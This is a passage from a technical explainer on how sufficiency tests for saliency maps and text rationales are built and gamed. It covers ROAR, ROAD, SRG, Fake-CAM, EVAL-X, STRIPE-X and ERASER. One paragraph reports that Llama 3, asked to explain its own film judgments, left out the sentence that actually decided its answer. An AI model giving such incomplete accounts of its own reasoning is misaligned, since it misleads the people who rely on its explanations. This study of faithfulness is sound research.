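2. Replace the top-scored 10% of pixels in each picture with the mean colour, and make further copies of the dataset with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
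3. Train a new network from random starting weights on each copy, five times, and record its test accuracy.

Better saliency methods make accuracy fall faster. Testing 18 methods on three image datasets this way required training 1,350 networks. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation were no better than a random ranking of the pixels. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine maps from several noisy copies of a picture, were far better. Ordinary SmoothGrad did worse than a single map.

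ROAR tests necessity. Its counterpart for sufficiency, keep-and-retrain, replaces the lowest-scored pixels, trains a new network on what remains and checks whether accuracy stays high. On ImageNet, this test has little room to separate good maps from bad ones. A network trained on a random tenth of the pixels reaches 63.53%, compared with 76.68% for full images, so a perfect choice of pixels can add only about 13 percentage points, unless the shape of the mask reveals the class.

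Keep-and-retrain also measures something different from an ordinary sufficiency test. It shows whether the kept features carry enough information for some network to learn the task, but the original network may not use that information. For example, suppose that a model has to tell whether a hidden signal z is positive, and that it receives three inputs blurred by the same noise n:

- x1 = z + n
- x2 = −z + n
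- x3 = n

The original model computes x1 − x3, which equals z, and ignores x2. For z = −1 and n = 5, the inputs are 4, 6 and 5, and the output is −1. If the tester keeps x1 and x2 and sets x3 to 0, the original model outputs 4, which has the wrong sign. A model retrained on x1 and x2 can compute (x1 − x2) / 2 and recover z exactly. So x1 and x2 pass keep-and-retrain but are not sufficient for the original model.

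Hooker and colleagues argue for retraining with a similar experiment. They generated data with 16 features, only four of which depended on the signal, and added shared noise to all 16. A deliberately wrong ranking put the 12 uninformative features first. Removing these features quickly lowered the model's accuracy without retraining, but with retraining accuracy stayed level until all 12 were gone. They conclude that the test without retraining wrongly rewards the bad ranking, which is right if the question is which features carry information about the signal. But the original model could have used the other 12 to cancel the noise, as x3 does above, in which case they mattered to its predictions.

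*Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) notes that ROAR measures which variables matter to a model's accuracy over a whole dataset, not which ones mattered to a particular prediction. Keep-and-retrain has the same limit, so it can't show whether the highlighted pixels were enough for the model's prediction on a particular photograph.

An alternative that takes less compute is to train a single model on inputs with missing features and then explain that model. Peter Hase, Harry Xie and Mohit Bansal proposed this for text classifiers in 2021. They were concerned that a model's response to an unfamiliar masked input reflects accidents of its training, such as its random starting weights, as well as what it learned from the data. Training on masked copies makes such inputs familiar. Jain and colleagues similarly trained a ResNet-50 with a random half of the patches removed,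 and its predictions then changed much less when patches were missing.

If a model is trained on masked inputs and that version is deployed, the tester examines the same model that people use. If a model trained without masking is already in use, the test result applies only to the masked-trained version that would replace it. Masked training also doesn't determine which replacement value to use, since a network that has learned to ignore black patches may still react to blurred ones.

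### When the shape of the mask reveals the class

A retrained network can use any clue that the mask's shape gives about the class. Rong and colleagues measured how strong this clue is on CIFAR-10, a dataset of photographs in ten categories, by training a network only on masks that showed which pixels a saliency method had chosen. With one method's masks, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network given the full photographs.

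They use mutual information, I, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the picture after filling. Then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side is what a retrained network can learn about the class. The test is meant to measure only the first term on the right, the information that the pixel values add once the mask is known. The second term is the information in the mask, and the third is what the mask would still add once the filled picture is known. If the removed pixels all have one reserved colour, the picture reveals the mask, so the third term is zero and nothing offsets the second term.

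When the tester removes the lowest-scored pixels first and retrains the model, a mask that leaks the class can inflate the sufficiency result by keeping accuracy high, even if the remaining pixels carry little information about the class. With mean-colour filling, a SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients was the best of four related methods when the lowest-scored pixels were removed first and the worst when the highest-scored pixels were removed first.

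Rong and colleagues propose noisy linear imputation, which estimates each missing pixel from its eight neighbours. The four direct neighbours have a weight of 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12 each. If the direct neighbours have a value of 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the estimate is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. The method then adds a little random noise so that a network can't detect the exact formula. If neighbouring pixels are also missing, it solves the equations for all of them together. A network trained to spot filled pixels found nearly all of them when they were filled with a fixed colour, and far fewer when they were filled with this method.

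They call the full procedure Remove and Debias (ROAD). It fills the gaps this way and skips retraining. To check it, they ranked eight saliency methods with different versions of the test and computed the rank correlation between the rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Rankings compared | Fixed colour | Noisy linear imputation |
|---|---|---|
| Top pixels first against lowest first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
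| Top pixels first against lowest first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| Retraining against no retraining, top first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| Retraining against no retraining, lowest first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

The last row matters most for sufficiency because the test ranks saliency methods almost the same there with or without retraining. Testing one saliency method on the same hardware took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 seconds with ROAR.

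Agreement between the two removal orders does not prove that either is right, and Rong and colleagues add that perfect agreement may not be desirable, since one method may be especially good at finding irrelevant pixels. Interpolation could also favour scattered maps over compact ones in a sufficiency test. Neighbouring pixels in CIFAR-10 have a correlation of 0.89, so kept pixels scattered across the picture could be enough to rebuild a rough version of it, whereas a compact region of the same size leaves most of the removed pixels with no kept pixels nearby.

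### How much the choice changes the ranking

Blücher and colleagues combined five replacements, four region sizes and two versions of ResNet-50 into 40 test set-ups. They used each to rank six saliency methods and a random map on the same 100 ImageNet pictures. The set-ups gave 17 different rankings when the top-scored regions were removed first, and 23 when the lowest-scored regions were removed first, which is the sufficiency order. In one sufficiency comparison of three methods, Integrated Gradients came last when the removed regions were filled with patches from training photographs and first when a diffusion model filled them. A researcher who wanted to promote a method could probably find a set-up in which it ranks first.

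Better replacements do not solve this for sufficiency. Blücher and colleagues first compute the area under the curve for random removal, which they call R-OMS. It is high when the network still recognises pictures with random gaps. A map is informative only if it beats this random result, and the class score can't exceed 1, so the most that a map can gain on LeRF (least relevant first) is

1 − R-OMS

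On LeRF (least relevant first), if a diffusion model fills random gaps so well that R-OMS is 0.8, the best possible map can gain only 0.2. A crude filling with an R-OMS of 0.2 allows a gain of 0.8, but the network's outputs are less reliable. On MoRF (most relevant first), the possible gain equals R-OMS, so a realistic filling makes the test both more reliable and more informative. In the experiments, the spread between saliency methods correlated with R-OMS at −0.92 on LeRF and 0.88 on MoRF. LeRF rankings were most consistent at intermediate values of R-OMS.

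Their remedy is to subtract the MoRF area from the LeRF area, which they call symmetric relevance gain, or SRG. The random result cancels out:

SRG = (LeRF − R-OMS) + (R-OMS − MoRF) = LeRF − MoRF

SRG ranks saliency maps by the gap between the LeRF and MoRF areas, which Samek and colleagues had used to choose between ways of erasing pixels. Under SRG, the 40 set-ups gave just seven different rankings, which differed only among neighbouring and low-ranked methods. One formula in the SRG paper swaps the labels of the two areas, but the paper's definition of SRG and its diagram treat a high LeRF and a low MoRF as good, as does *LibraGrad* (2024). *LibraGrad* averages LeRF with 100 minus MoRF in percentage points, so a random map scores 50 there instead of 0.

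SRG gets this stability by combining sufficiency with necessity. In both the max and min models of the previous section, the maps A1, A2 and A3 have SRG scores of −0.25, 0 and 0.25. The order is correct, but the scores don't distinguish the two models, even though x1 alone is sufficient in only one of them. A tester still has to look at the LeRF curve to see whether the highlighted features are sufficient.

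A saliency method can also score higher if it uses the same replacement as the test. Blücher and colleagues computed Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features, by hiding regions in different ways. The scores were highest when the map and the test used the same filling. When the test used simple inpainting from nearby pixels, Shapley values computed with that inpainting scored 0.47, and those computed with the mean colour scored 0.40. Both beat the best method that didn't hide regions, which scored 0.35.

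Results can depend on the replacement, so choosing it after seeing the scores can introduce bias. *MambaLIFT* (2026) chose mean-colour replacement in advance as its main test and ran it on 1,000 pictures that were not used to tune the method. It then repeated the test with a 10-pixel blur, using the same maps.

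## Can a useless saliency map pass the test?

Choosing the replacement for removed features in advance stops a researcher from picking the one that makes a method look good, but a saliency map can still pass a sufficiency test for a bad reason. It can keep nearly the whole input, or it can keep very little but in a pattern that reveals the answer.

### A map that keeps everything

*Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* demonstrates the problem of keeping too much with Fake-CAM, a deliberately uninformative map. Like Grad-CAM, it adds up the grids of the network's pattern detectors, but it uses the same constant weights for every picture and class, with a zero in the top-left corner. The paper describes the result as a map that equals 1 everywhere except at that corner pixel. Constant weights alone would give the average of the grids, so the map must not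 depend on the detectors' responses either. Multiplying a photograph by this map blacks out one pixel and leaves the rest unchanged.

The paper reports results for all 50,000 photographs in the ImageNet validation set. Average Increase is its name for Increase in Confidence.

| Network and map | Average Drop % (lower is better) | Average Increase % (higher is better) | Insertion % (higher is better) | Deletion % (lower is better) |
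|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, Fake-CAM | 0.15 | 45.51 | 35.70 | 32.87 |
| VGG-16, Grad-CAM | 66.42 | 5.92 | 19.56 | 11.12 |
| VGG-16, Score-CAM | 26.13 | 24.75 | 47.00 | 9.52 |
| ResNet-50, Fake-CAM | 0.38 | 47.54 | 38.72 | 38.06 |
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 32.99 | 24.27 | 48.48 | 17.49 |
| ResNet-50, Score-CAM | 8.61 | 46.00 | 54.16 | 13.33 |

Fake-CAM has an almost perfect Average Drop because it keeps every pixel except one. If S contains every feature, then f(x keeping S) equals f(x), so S is sufficient and the drop is zero for any model and any picture.

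Fake-CAM's Average Increase has a different cause. Blacking out one corner pixel raises the confidence slightly on some pictures and lowers it slightly on others. The measure counts a rise of any size, so the result is close to a coin toss. The paper reports that Fake-CAM beat the real methods on both measures for all six networks, but in its results Score-CAM had a higher Average Increase on ResNet-101 (47.93 against 43.98) and ResNeXt-101 (47.70 against 42.43).

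Insertion uses only the ranking of the pixels, and Fake-CAM gives all but one of them the same score, so its insertion curve depends on how the software orders ties. Fake-CAM still beat Grad-CAM on VGG-16, which reflects the weakness of Grad-CAM's map on that network more than any merit of Fake-CAM. Fake-CAM had the worst insertion score on the other five networks and the worst deletion score on all six. Ordered tests are harder to pass with a nearly constant map because they also run the model when only a few pixels are visible.

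### Charging for size

The paper's remedy is a combined score, Average DCC or ADCC, that charges a map for its size. It has three parts, each between 0 and 1:

- Coherency: the tester multiplies the picture by its map, computes a new map for the result, and correlates the two maps. A rescaling turns the correlation of −1 to 1 into a score of 0 to 1.
- Complexity: the sum of the map's absolute values. The reported percentages fit a sum divided by the number of pixels, so a map of ones has a complexity of 1.
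- Average Drop, as a fraction.

ADCC is the harmonic mean of coherency and the complements of the other two:

ADCC = 3 / [1/Coherency + 1/(1 − Complexity) + 1/(1 − Average Drop)]

ADCC is a harmonic mean, so it falls towards zero when any one of its parts does. Fake-CAM covers all but one of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 by 224 picture, so its 1 − Complexity is 1/50,176 and its ADCC is about 3/50,178, or 0.006%. The paper reports 0.01%. For Grad-CAM on VGG-16, the parts are 0.69, 0.84 and 0.34, and the ADCC is 0.54. Score-CAM has the highest ADCC, 0.82.

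ADCC gives a low score to Fake-CAM, but it also fixes how much lost confidence a smaller map can make up for, and the idea of sufficiency doesn't determine that amount. On ResNeXt-50, Grad-CAM had the best ADCC (76.09%, against 75.38% for Score-CAM) because its smaller maps made up for a larger loss of confidence (28.06%, against 7.20%).

Dabkowski and Gal, who looked for the smallest sufficient region, used a different rate. Their saliency metric draws the smallest box around the highlighted pixels, crops the picture to the box, enlarges the crop and runs the classifier on it. With a for the box's share of the picture and p for the confidence, the score is

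log(max(a, 0.05)) − log(p)

and lower is better. Above the 5% floor, this is the logarithm of a/p. A box covering 10% of the picture that leaves the model 0.4 confident therefore ties with a box covering 25% that leaves it fully confident.

A map can also be small and still have nothing to do with the model. Suppose a fixed disc in the middle of the frame has a complexity of 0.3, and keeping only the pixels inside it lowers the model's confidence by just 20% on average, because photographers tend to centre their subjects. The disc never changes, so its coherency is a perfect 1, and its ADCC is 0.82, as good as Score-CAM's on VGG-16.

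Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* by giving every photograph the same map, a smooth bump at the centre. They scored it with ResNet-50 on 1,000 pictures from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Its insertion score was 0.74, above four of the five earlier saliency methods in the comparison and just below the fifth (0.75). On Dabkowski and Gal's metric, where lower is better, it beat all five, with −0.97 against −0.85 for the best of them. But it did poorly on deletion, scoring 0.66, which is worse than the 0.45 of a random map.

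### One pixel that reveals the answer

Limiting how many pixels a method may keep doesn't stop it from encoding the answer in which pixels it keeps. Suppose a collection holds equal numbers of cat and dog photographs, and both top corners show the same grey wall in every photograph. A "saliency method" runs a hidden classifier that is right 98% of the time. It keeps only the top-left pixel if the classifier's answer is "cat" and only the top-right pixel if it is "dog". It replaces every other pixel with a special value that no real pixel has.

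The kept pixel contains no evidence about cats or dogs. Whether this map passes a sufficiency test depends on which model the tester runs.

| Model that receives the single pixel | What it has learned about a lone grey corner | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The original network | nothing, since it never trained on such pictures | about 50% |
| A network retrained on these one-pixel pictures | left means cat, right means dog | 98% |
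| A network trained on randomly masked pictures | a grey corner is as common with cats as with dogs | about 50% |

A useless map can therefore pass keep-and-retrain. Rong and colleagues measured the same leak when they trained a network on masks alone.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, showed that ordinary training can produce such a code unintentionally. They studied methods that jointly train a selector network, which chooses the features to keep for each input, and a predictor network, which classifies the input from those features alone. The training rewards correct predictions from few features. One of these methods, L2X, reached 96.0% accuracy on handwritten digits when its selector kept a single pixel. The selector had classified the digit and passed the answer to the predictor through the pixel's position.

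A digit image has 784 pixels, so a selector that keeps one pixel can send 784 different messages through its choice, and it needs only ten, one for each digit. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the input fully determines the class and there are at least as many features as classes, methods with such a selector will keep at most one feature at the optimum. The size penalty that fixes Fake-CAM is part of the cause, because encoding the class in one pixel gives the right prediction with the smallest penalty.

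### An evaluator trained on random masks

Jethani and colleagues proposed EVAL-X to catch these codes. It is a separate network trained to predict the label from randomly masked inputs, with each feature kept independently with probability one half, regardless of the image. The masks therefore carry no information about the class, and the network can learn only from the values that remain. With perfect training, it would return the true probability of each label given any subset of features. To test a saliency method, the tester gives EVAL-X the features that the method kept and records the network's accuracy.

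| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor on digits | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| Real-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

Guessing among ten digits gives about 10% accuracy, so L2X's pixel was almost useless for identifying the digit. Real-X does better because it trains its predictor on random masks too, so the predictor can't learn to decode the selector's choices.

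They repeated the test on chest X-rays, where the task was to tell enlarged hearts from normal ones. A network given the full images was 78.0% accurate. L2X reached 75.0% with its own predictor but 54.0% under EVAL-X. Two radiologists then ranked four methods on 50 X-rays by whether the kept areas were enough for a diagnosis. Real-X ranked first, with an average rank of 1.08, and L2X ranked last, with 3.57.

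However, EVAL-X can be unfamiliar with small selections. The coin tosses in its training leave about 392 of a digit's 784 pixels visible, give or take a few dozen, so a picture with one visible pixel is as unfamiliar to EVAL-X as it is to the original network. EVAL-X is clearly right to score a background pixel as worthless. But a small selection that does hold evidence could score low because the input is unfamiliar, as in the previous section. Jethani and colleagues found that EVAL-X performed similarly to separate models trained for each subset of features. A tester could also vary the share of visible pixels during training.

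### When a hidden feature makes the choice

Some codes are harder to detect. Jethani and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts the risk of death for patients with chest pain. Troponin is a blood marker of heart injury. If it is abnormal, a heart scan is the useful evidence, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be. A saliency method that shows only the scan or only the X-ray has used the troponin value to choose between them without showing that value. They call troponin a control flow feature.

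Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a definition that covers both this case and the corner pixels. An explanation consists of the values it keeps and the fact that the method chose to keep those particular features. It is encoding if, for some selections that really occur,

P(label | kept values, and the method chose these features) ≠ P(label | kept values)

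In the corner-pixel example, the probability of "cat" is 0.5 given that the top-left corner is grey, but 0.98 given that the method chose that corner. A method that keeps the same features for every input cannot encode the prediction in its choice of features, because that choice doesn't depend on the input.

The worked example has three inputs, a, b and c, each a fair coin toss of 0 or 1. The label equals a with probability 0.9 if c is 1, and equals b with probability 0.9 if c is 0. An encoding method keeps a when c is 1 and b when c is 0, and never keeps c. If it keeps a and a is 1, then given only that value, the label is 1 with probability 0.7, because the label depends on a only half the time. Knowing that the method chose a raises this probability to 0.9, because it means c is 1.

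Puli and colleagues score EVAL-X by the average log probability it gives the true label. A perfect score is 0, and guessing gives −0.69.

| What the method keeps | Encoding? | EVAL-X score | STRIPE-X score |
|---|---|---|---|
| c and whichever of a and b it points to | no | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Only whichever of a and b the hidden c points to | yes | −0.44 | −2.48 |
| Always a | no | −0.61 | −0.61 |
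| Always c | no | −0.69 | −0.69 |

The best-scoring explanation doesn't encode, and Puli and colleagues prove that this holds for EVAL-X in general. They call this property weak detection. Strong detection would require every non-encoding explanation to score above every encoding one. EVAL-X doesn't have this property, since the encoding explanation scores −0.44 and a non-encoding one scores −0.61. This matters when explanations have a size limit. If a method may keep only one feature, the −0.33 explanation is not allowed, and the encoding one has the best remaining score.

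The choice of score matters as well, because accuracy can miss encoding. When EVAL-X receives only the feature that the encoding method kept, it predicts that the label matches that feature and is right 90% of the time. It is also right 90% of the time when the explanation includes c, so only the predicted probabilities distinguish the two explanations. On one of Jethani and colleagues' synthetic datasets, L2X kept the control flow feature in 24.3% of cases and Real-X in all of them, but their accuracies under EVAL-X were 68.4% and 68.6%.

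STRIPE-X, the score that Puli and colleagues propose, subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × (information that the choice of features adds about the label)

The information term is zero exactly when the explanation doesn't encode. In the example above it is 0.10, and with their setting of α = 20, the penalty is 2.04. When the two labels are equally common, any explanation that doesn't encode scores at least −0.69, so a lower score means the explanation encodes.

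They tested the scores on pictures made of four patches. Each picture was labelled "dog" or "cat" after the animal at either the top right or the bottom right, and a colour patch determined which one.

| Explanation | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|
| The colour and the animal it points to | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Only the animal that the colour points to | −0.41 | −0.87 |
| Always the bottom-right patch | −0.61 | −0.61 |
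| A patch whose position stands for the label | −0.69 | −5.95 |

EVAL-X scored the position code as worthless, but it scored the animal without its colour higher than the fixed patch. Real-X was designed to prevent encoding, but when Puli and colleagues limited it to one patch, it kept only the animal that the colour indicated, on every picture in the dataset. It encoded because the size limit allowed no better selection.

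STRIPE-X is more a detector of codes than a measure of how useful a map is. It ranks the fixed patch, which shows the wrong animal half of the time, above a map that always shows the right one. Its guarantee is also weaker than the name "strong detector" suggests. The proof shows only that for any pair of explanations, some α is large enough to rank them correctly, and the α needed depends on the pair. A code that adds only 0.001 to the information would lower the score by 0.02 at α = 20, too little to change many rankings. Estimating the information term also requires a trained classifier, which can make errors.

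A language model's explanation of its own output can encode in the same way. Puli and colleagues gave Llama 3 short reviews of the form "My day was … and the movie was …", followed by either "that is it" or an instruction to swap the two adjectives. They asked it to judge the film and to select every word on which the selection depended. In more than 70% of cases, it selected the adjective that applied to the film but not the closing sentence, which determined which adjective applied. Its STRIPE-X score was −2.78.

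### Is the original model a safer judge?

The corner pixels did not fool the original network, so a tester might avoid retrained and masked-trained evaluators altogether. This is partly justified, because EVAL-X learns from labels in the data and so, like keep-and-retrain, measures whether the kept features support the label, not whether the model relied on them. Puli and colleagues suggest drawing the labels from the model's own predictions when the goal is to explain the model, but the evaluator is still a different network.

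Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) exploited this gap in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*. They took a model's prediction of whether a film review was positive or negative, then kept the words in the review that were most typical of that label in the training data. The selection used nothing from the model except the predicted label.

| Tokens kept | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
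|---|---|
| 1 | 61.5% |
| 5 | 77.6% |
| 10 | 83.7% |
| 100 | 92.4% |

The model itself was right 92.5% of the time. Hsia and colleagues count a drop of more than 10 points as detection, so EVAL-X detects this method when it keeps one or five tokens (words or pieces of words) but not when it keeps ten or more. They present the result as a near-optimal score for an encoding method, which seems to contradict the proof that EVAL-X's best explanation never encodes. But the proof is about probabilities, and Hsia and colleagues measured accuracy and ranking, which can be high even when the probabilities are wrong.

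Hsia and colleagues also show that the original model can produce inflated scores. They wrapped a classifier in a second model that detects whether an input is a complete text, only the highlighted words, or the text without them. The wrapper passes complete texts to the classifier. Given only the words highlighted for a label, it returns that label with confidence 1, and given the text without those words, it assigns the label confidence 0. The wrapped model makes the same predictions and produces the same highlights on complete texts, but it usually scores higher on sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

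They define sufficiency as the confidence on the highlighted words minus the confidence on the full text, so higher is better, which is the reverse of the sign that Sridhar and colleagues use. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the wrapper raised sufficiency for Integrated Gradients from 0.00 to 0.25 and for LIME from 0.08 to 0.26. On film reviews the average gain was only 0.05, because the classifier was already 85.8% confident when given only the highlighted words. Comprehensiveness had more room to improve there and rose by 0.59 on average. (Their table has identical figures for random highlights on both datasets, so one of those rows is probably a copying error.)

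Such a wrapper would have to be built deliberately, but it shows that a model's behaviour on complete inputs does not constrain its behaviour on masked ones. Two models can make the same predictions on complete inputs, with the same highlights, and get different sufficiency scores.

A map can also mislead the original model by leaving out features. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, point out that most saliency methods explain one chosen class, so the top features omit evidence against that class. In their example, a patient has a 55% chance of returning to hospital, but the chance appears to be 80% if the highlighted text omits "denies" from "denies chest pain". They prove that when a method explains the true label, the kept features can predict that label better on average than the whole input does. Explaining the predicted label instead removes this average advantage,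 but a map can still make the prediction look too certain on individual inputs.

Their remedy is to use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare the model's whole distribution over the classes before and after, and to prefer maps that change it least. Suppose the model gives 55% for return and 45% against on the full text.

| Chance of return from the kept words | Fall in confidence (lower is better) | Divergence (lower is better) |
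|---|---|---|
| 80% | −0.25 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.05 | 0.005 |

An ordinary sufficiency test gives the best scores to words that make the model overconfident, whereas the divergence is best for words that leave the model almost as unsure as it was on the full input.

### A map for every label

Gupta and colleagues look for a different failure in the original network. They ask whether a method that can find pixels that make the network classify a photograph as "bird" can also find pixels in the same photograph that make the network classify it as "frog". On one small photograph of a bird, the network gave "bird" a probability of at least 0.99 and "frog" at most 0.00001. With a mask made for "frog", the area under the insertion curve for "frog" was 0.71. In a photograph of a ship, a mask made for "cat" raised the area for "cat" to 0.18.

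They compare a saliency map to a proof that the model assigns a label. A good proof system can prove true statements (completeness) and cannot prove false ones (soundness). An ordinary sufficiency test checks only completeness. Suppose the model labels an image "bird", but a method can also find a mask that makes it output "frog". Then a mask that preserves the "bird" output is poor evidence that the highlighted pixels produced that answer.

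So a method has to supply a map for every label. Let f(x, a) be the model's probability for label a on the full input, and g(x, a) the area under the insertion curve, with grey as the replacement, for the map made for a. Then

Completeness = min(max(g, 0.01) / f, 1)

Soundness = min(max(f, 0.001) / g, 1)

Both have a maximum of 1, and higher is better. The small constants stop labels with tiny probabilities from dominating the ratios. For each picture, the tester takes the worst value over all labels, then averages over pictures. This completeness is unrelated to the Integrated Gradients property of the same name.

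One of their pictures shows a desk with a computer, for which the model gives "desk" 0.67 and "desktop computer" 0.13. They compared maps from their own method, with either a strong or a weak preference for smooth masks, and from an earlier method by Phang and colleagues.

| Map | g for "desk" | g for "desktop computer" | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong smoothing | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
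| Weak smoothing | 0.70 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Phang and colleagues | 0.43 | about 0.08 | 0.58 | 1 |

If we tested only the label "desk", we would choose weak smoothing. But the weakly smoothed mask for "desktop computer" makes the model more than twice as confident in that label as it was on the full picture.

The method searches for a separate mask for each picture and label. It pastes the kept pixels onto a random training photograph, adjusts the mask until the model gives the label a high probability, and penalises large or ragged masks. The Imagenette test shows the effect of the smoothing.

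| Map | Insertion | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues, strong smoothing | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Same, weak smoothing | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Same, strong smoothing but a finer mask | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Same, grey filling during the search | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Phang and colleagues | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Gradient times input | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Fixed bump in the centre | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
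| Random | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.69 |

The variants with weak smoothing and the finer mask rank first and second on insertion, but their soundness is lower than a random map's. Researchers had justified smoothing because it makes masks look more natural to people, and these results give a reason for it that doesn't depend on how masks look to people. The random map's soundness of 0.69 also shows that soundness means little without completeness, since a map can avoid proving anything false by proving nothing at all.

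The scores come from running the original network on images whose removed pixels are filled with grey, and Gupta and colleagues say that trained networks generally keep working on such inputs. This is doubtful, because Jain and colleagues found that ResNet-50 can label masked images as crossword puzzles. Some of the measured losses in completeness may therefore come from missingness bias.

A method can also raise its soundness by never searching for a mask that proves a wrong label. The method of Phang and colleagues does this, because it makes one mask for the top label and returns it for all the others. When Gupta and colleagues made their own method do the same, its soundness rose sharply and its completeness didn't fall. They therefore also report completeness for the labels that the model did not choose but gave a probability of at least 0.01. Methods that reuse one mask score badly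 on this measure.

The same loophole would let Fake-CAM pass if the tester made only one comparison, keeping everything the map marks. Fake-CAM would then return almost the original probability for every label, so it would be both complete and sound. The framework prevents this by using the insertion curve, which gives every map the same number of pixels at each step.

Soundness is also open to objection as a standard, because a faithful method can score low on it when some inputs raise the model's output and others lower it. Suppose a model computes 3a + 2b − c, all inputs are 1, and the label is the sign of the output. The output is 4, so the label is positive, but keeping only c gives −1, which changes the label to negative. A method that must return the features supporting "negative" would be right to return c, because c lowers the output, but this answer counts against the method's soundness.

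Gupta and colleagues address this case for linear models by restricting which sets of features a method may keep. They shuffle the features once and allow only unbroken runs of a fixed length. A run of shuffled features is close to a random sample, so if it is long enough, its sum almost always has the same sign as the total. They prove that a run of suitable length can support the model's label and that, with high probability, none can support the opposite one. The required length grows with the logarithm of the number of features and shrinks as the model's margin, its distance from the opposite answer, increases. A smoothness penalty on an image mask has a similar effect, because it leaves the method fewer ways to pick out scattered pixels that happen to favour a label.

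## How is the test used on text and language models?

In text, the features are words, pieces of words or whole sentences. The tester shows the model only a selection of them, which researchers call a rationale. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) proposed the definitions that many tests on text use, along with a collection of seven datasets. In each dataset, people marked the passages that support the right answer, such as the phrases that make a film review positive or the sentence in a Wikipedia article that confirms a claim.

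### Two differences in probability

Let m(x) be the probability that a model gives its predicted class on the full text x, and let r be the rationale. DeYoung and colleagues define

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

Suppose a model classifies a review as positive with a confidence of 0.90. Its confidence is 0.85 given only the rationale and 0.30 given the review without the rationale. Sufficiency is the first drop in confidence, 0.05, and comprehensiveness is the second, 0.60. A good rationale has low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness.

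Some later papers turn the scale around. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, subtract the drop from 1 and treat a rise in confidence as no drop. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) ignores the probability and records only whether the predicted label survives, averaged over rationales of different sizes. The same review then has four different sufficiency scores:

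| Version | Calculation | Sufficiency | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeYoung and colleagues | 0.90 − 0.85 | 0.05 | lower |
| Hsia and colleagues | 0.85 − 0.90 | −0.05 | higher |
| Carton and colleagues | 1 − 0.05 | 0.95 | higher |
| *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, one rationale size | the label is still "positive" | 1 | higher |

The last version would also give a perfect score if the confidence fell from 0.90 to 0.51, because "positive" would still be the more likely label.

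Saliency methods score every token, so the tester has to decide how many to keep. DeYoung and colleagues suggest keeping as many tokens as people marked on average in that dataset. They also keep the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens in turn and average the drops in the model's confidence. For example, if the confidence is 0.90 on the full text and 0.40, 0.60, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.90 at those shares, the drops are 0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05 and 0, and their average is 0.20.

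ERASER's printed formula has six terms, from bin 0 to bin 5. If bin 0 is an empty selection, it adds zero to the comprehensiveness sum and the whole drop in confidence from the full text to an empty one to the sufficiency sum. With a confidence of 0.50 on an empty text, the sufficiency average in the example becomes 0.23. Percentages mean little for short inputs. In ERASER, 1% of an average film review is about eight tokens, but 1% of an average e-SNLI sentence pair is a sixth of a token.

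DeYoung and colleagues scored three saliency methods (attention, gradient and LIME) and a random ordering of the tokens. Attention uses the weights that a network assigns to its tokens, and the other two methods work as they do for images. The table gives the average sufficiency for four of the seven datasets.

| Dataset | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.093 | 0.330 |
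| FEVER (does the text support a claim?) | 0.122 | 0.136 | 0.014 | 0.122 |
| e-SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 0.583 | 0.472 | 0.389 | 0.487 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 0.022 | 0.031 | −0.154 | 0.005 |

LIME had the best sufficiency on six of the seven datasets. It works by hiding words, as the test does, which may give it an advantage. Attention did no better than random tokens on FEVER and did worse on e-SNLI. On BoolQ, random tokens scored a nearly perfect 0.005 because the model's confidence hardly depended on its input. That model was also weak at the task, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.471.

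The benchmark has no sufficiency scores for systems in which one network extracts a rationale and another classifies it. DeYoung and colleagues regard such rationales as faithful by construction because the classifier receives nothing else, though they note in a footnote that this assumes the networks are independent. The assumption matters because jointly trained networks can encode the answer in which features they select, as happened with L2X.

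### What the model predicts on an empty text

Carton and colleagues tested rationales marked by people. In one dataset, WikiAttack, the task is to decide whether a Wikipedia comment is a personal attack. The annotators highlighted attacks, so a harmless comment usually has few highlighted words or none. For the comment "makes sense . have a good one .", the rationale was empty but had a sufficiency of 0.971 on Carton and colleagues' scale. The model had learned to answer "no attack" by default, so it gave that answer even to an empty text.

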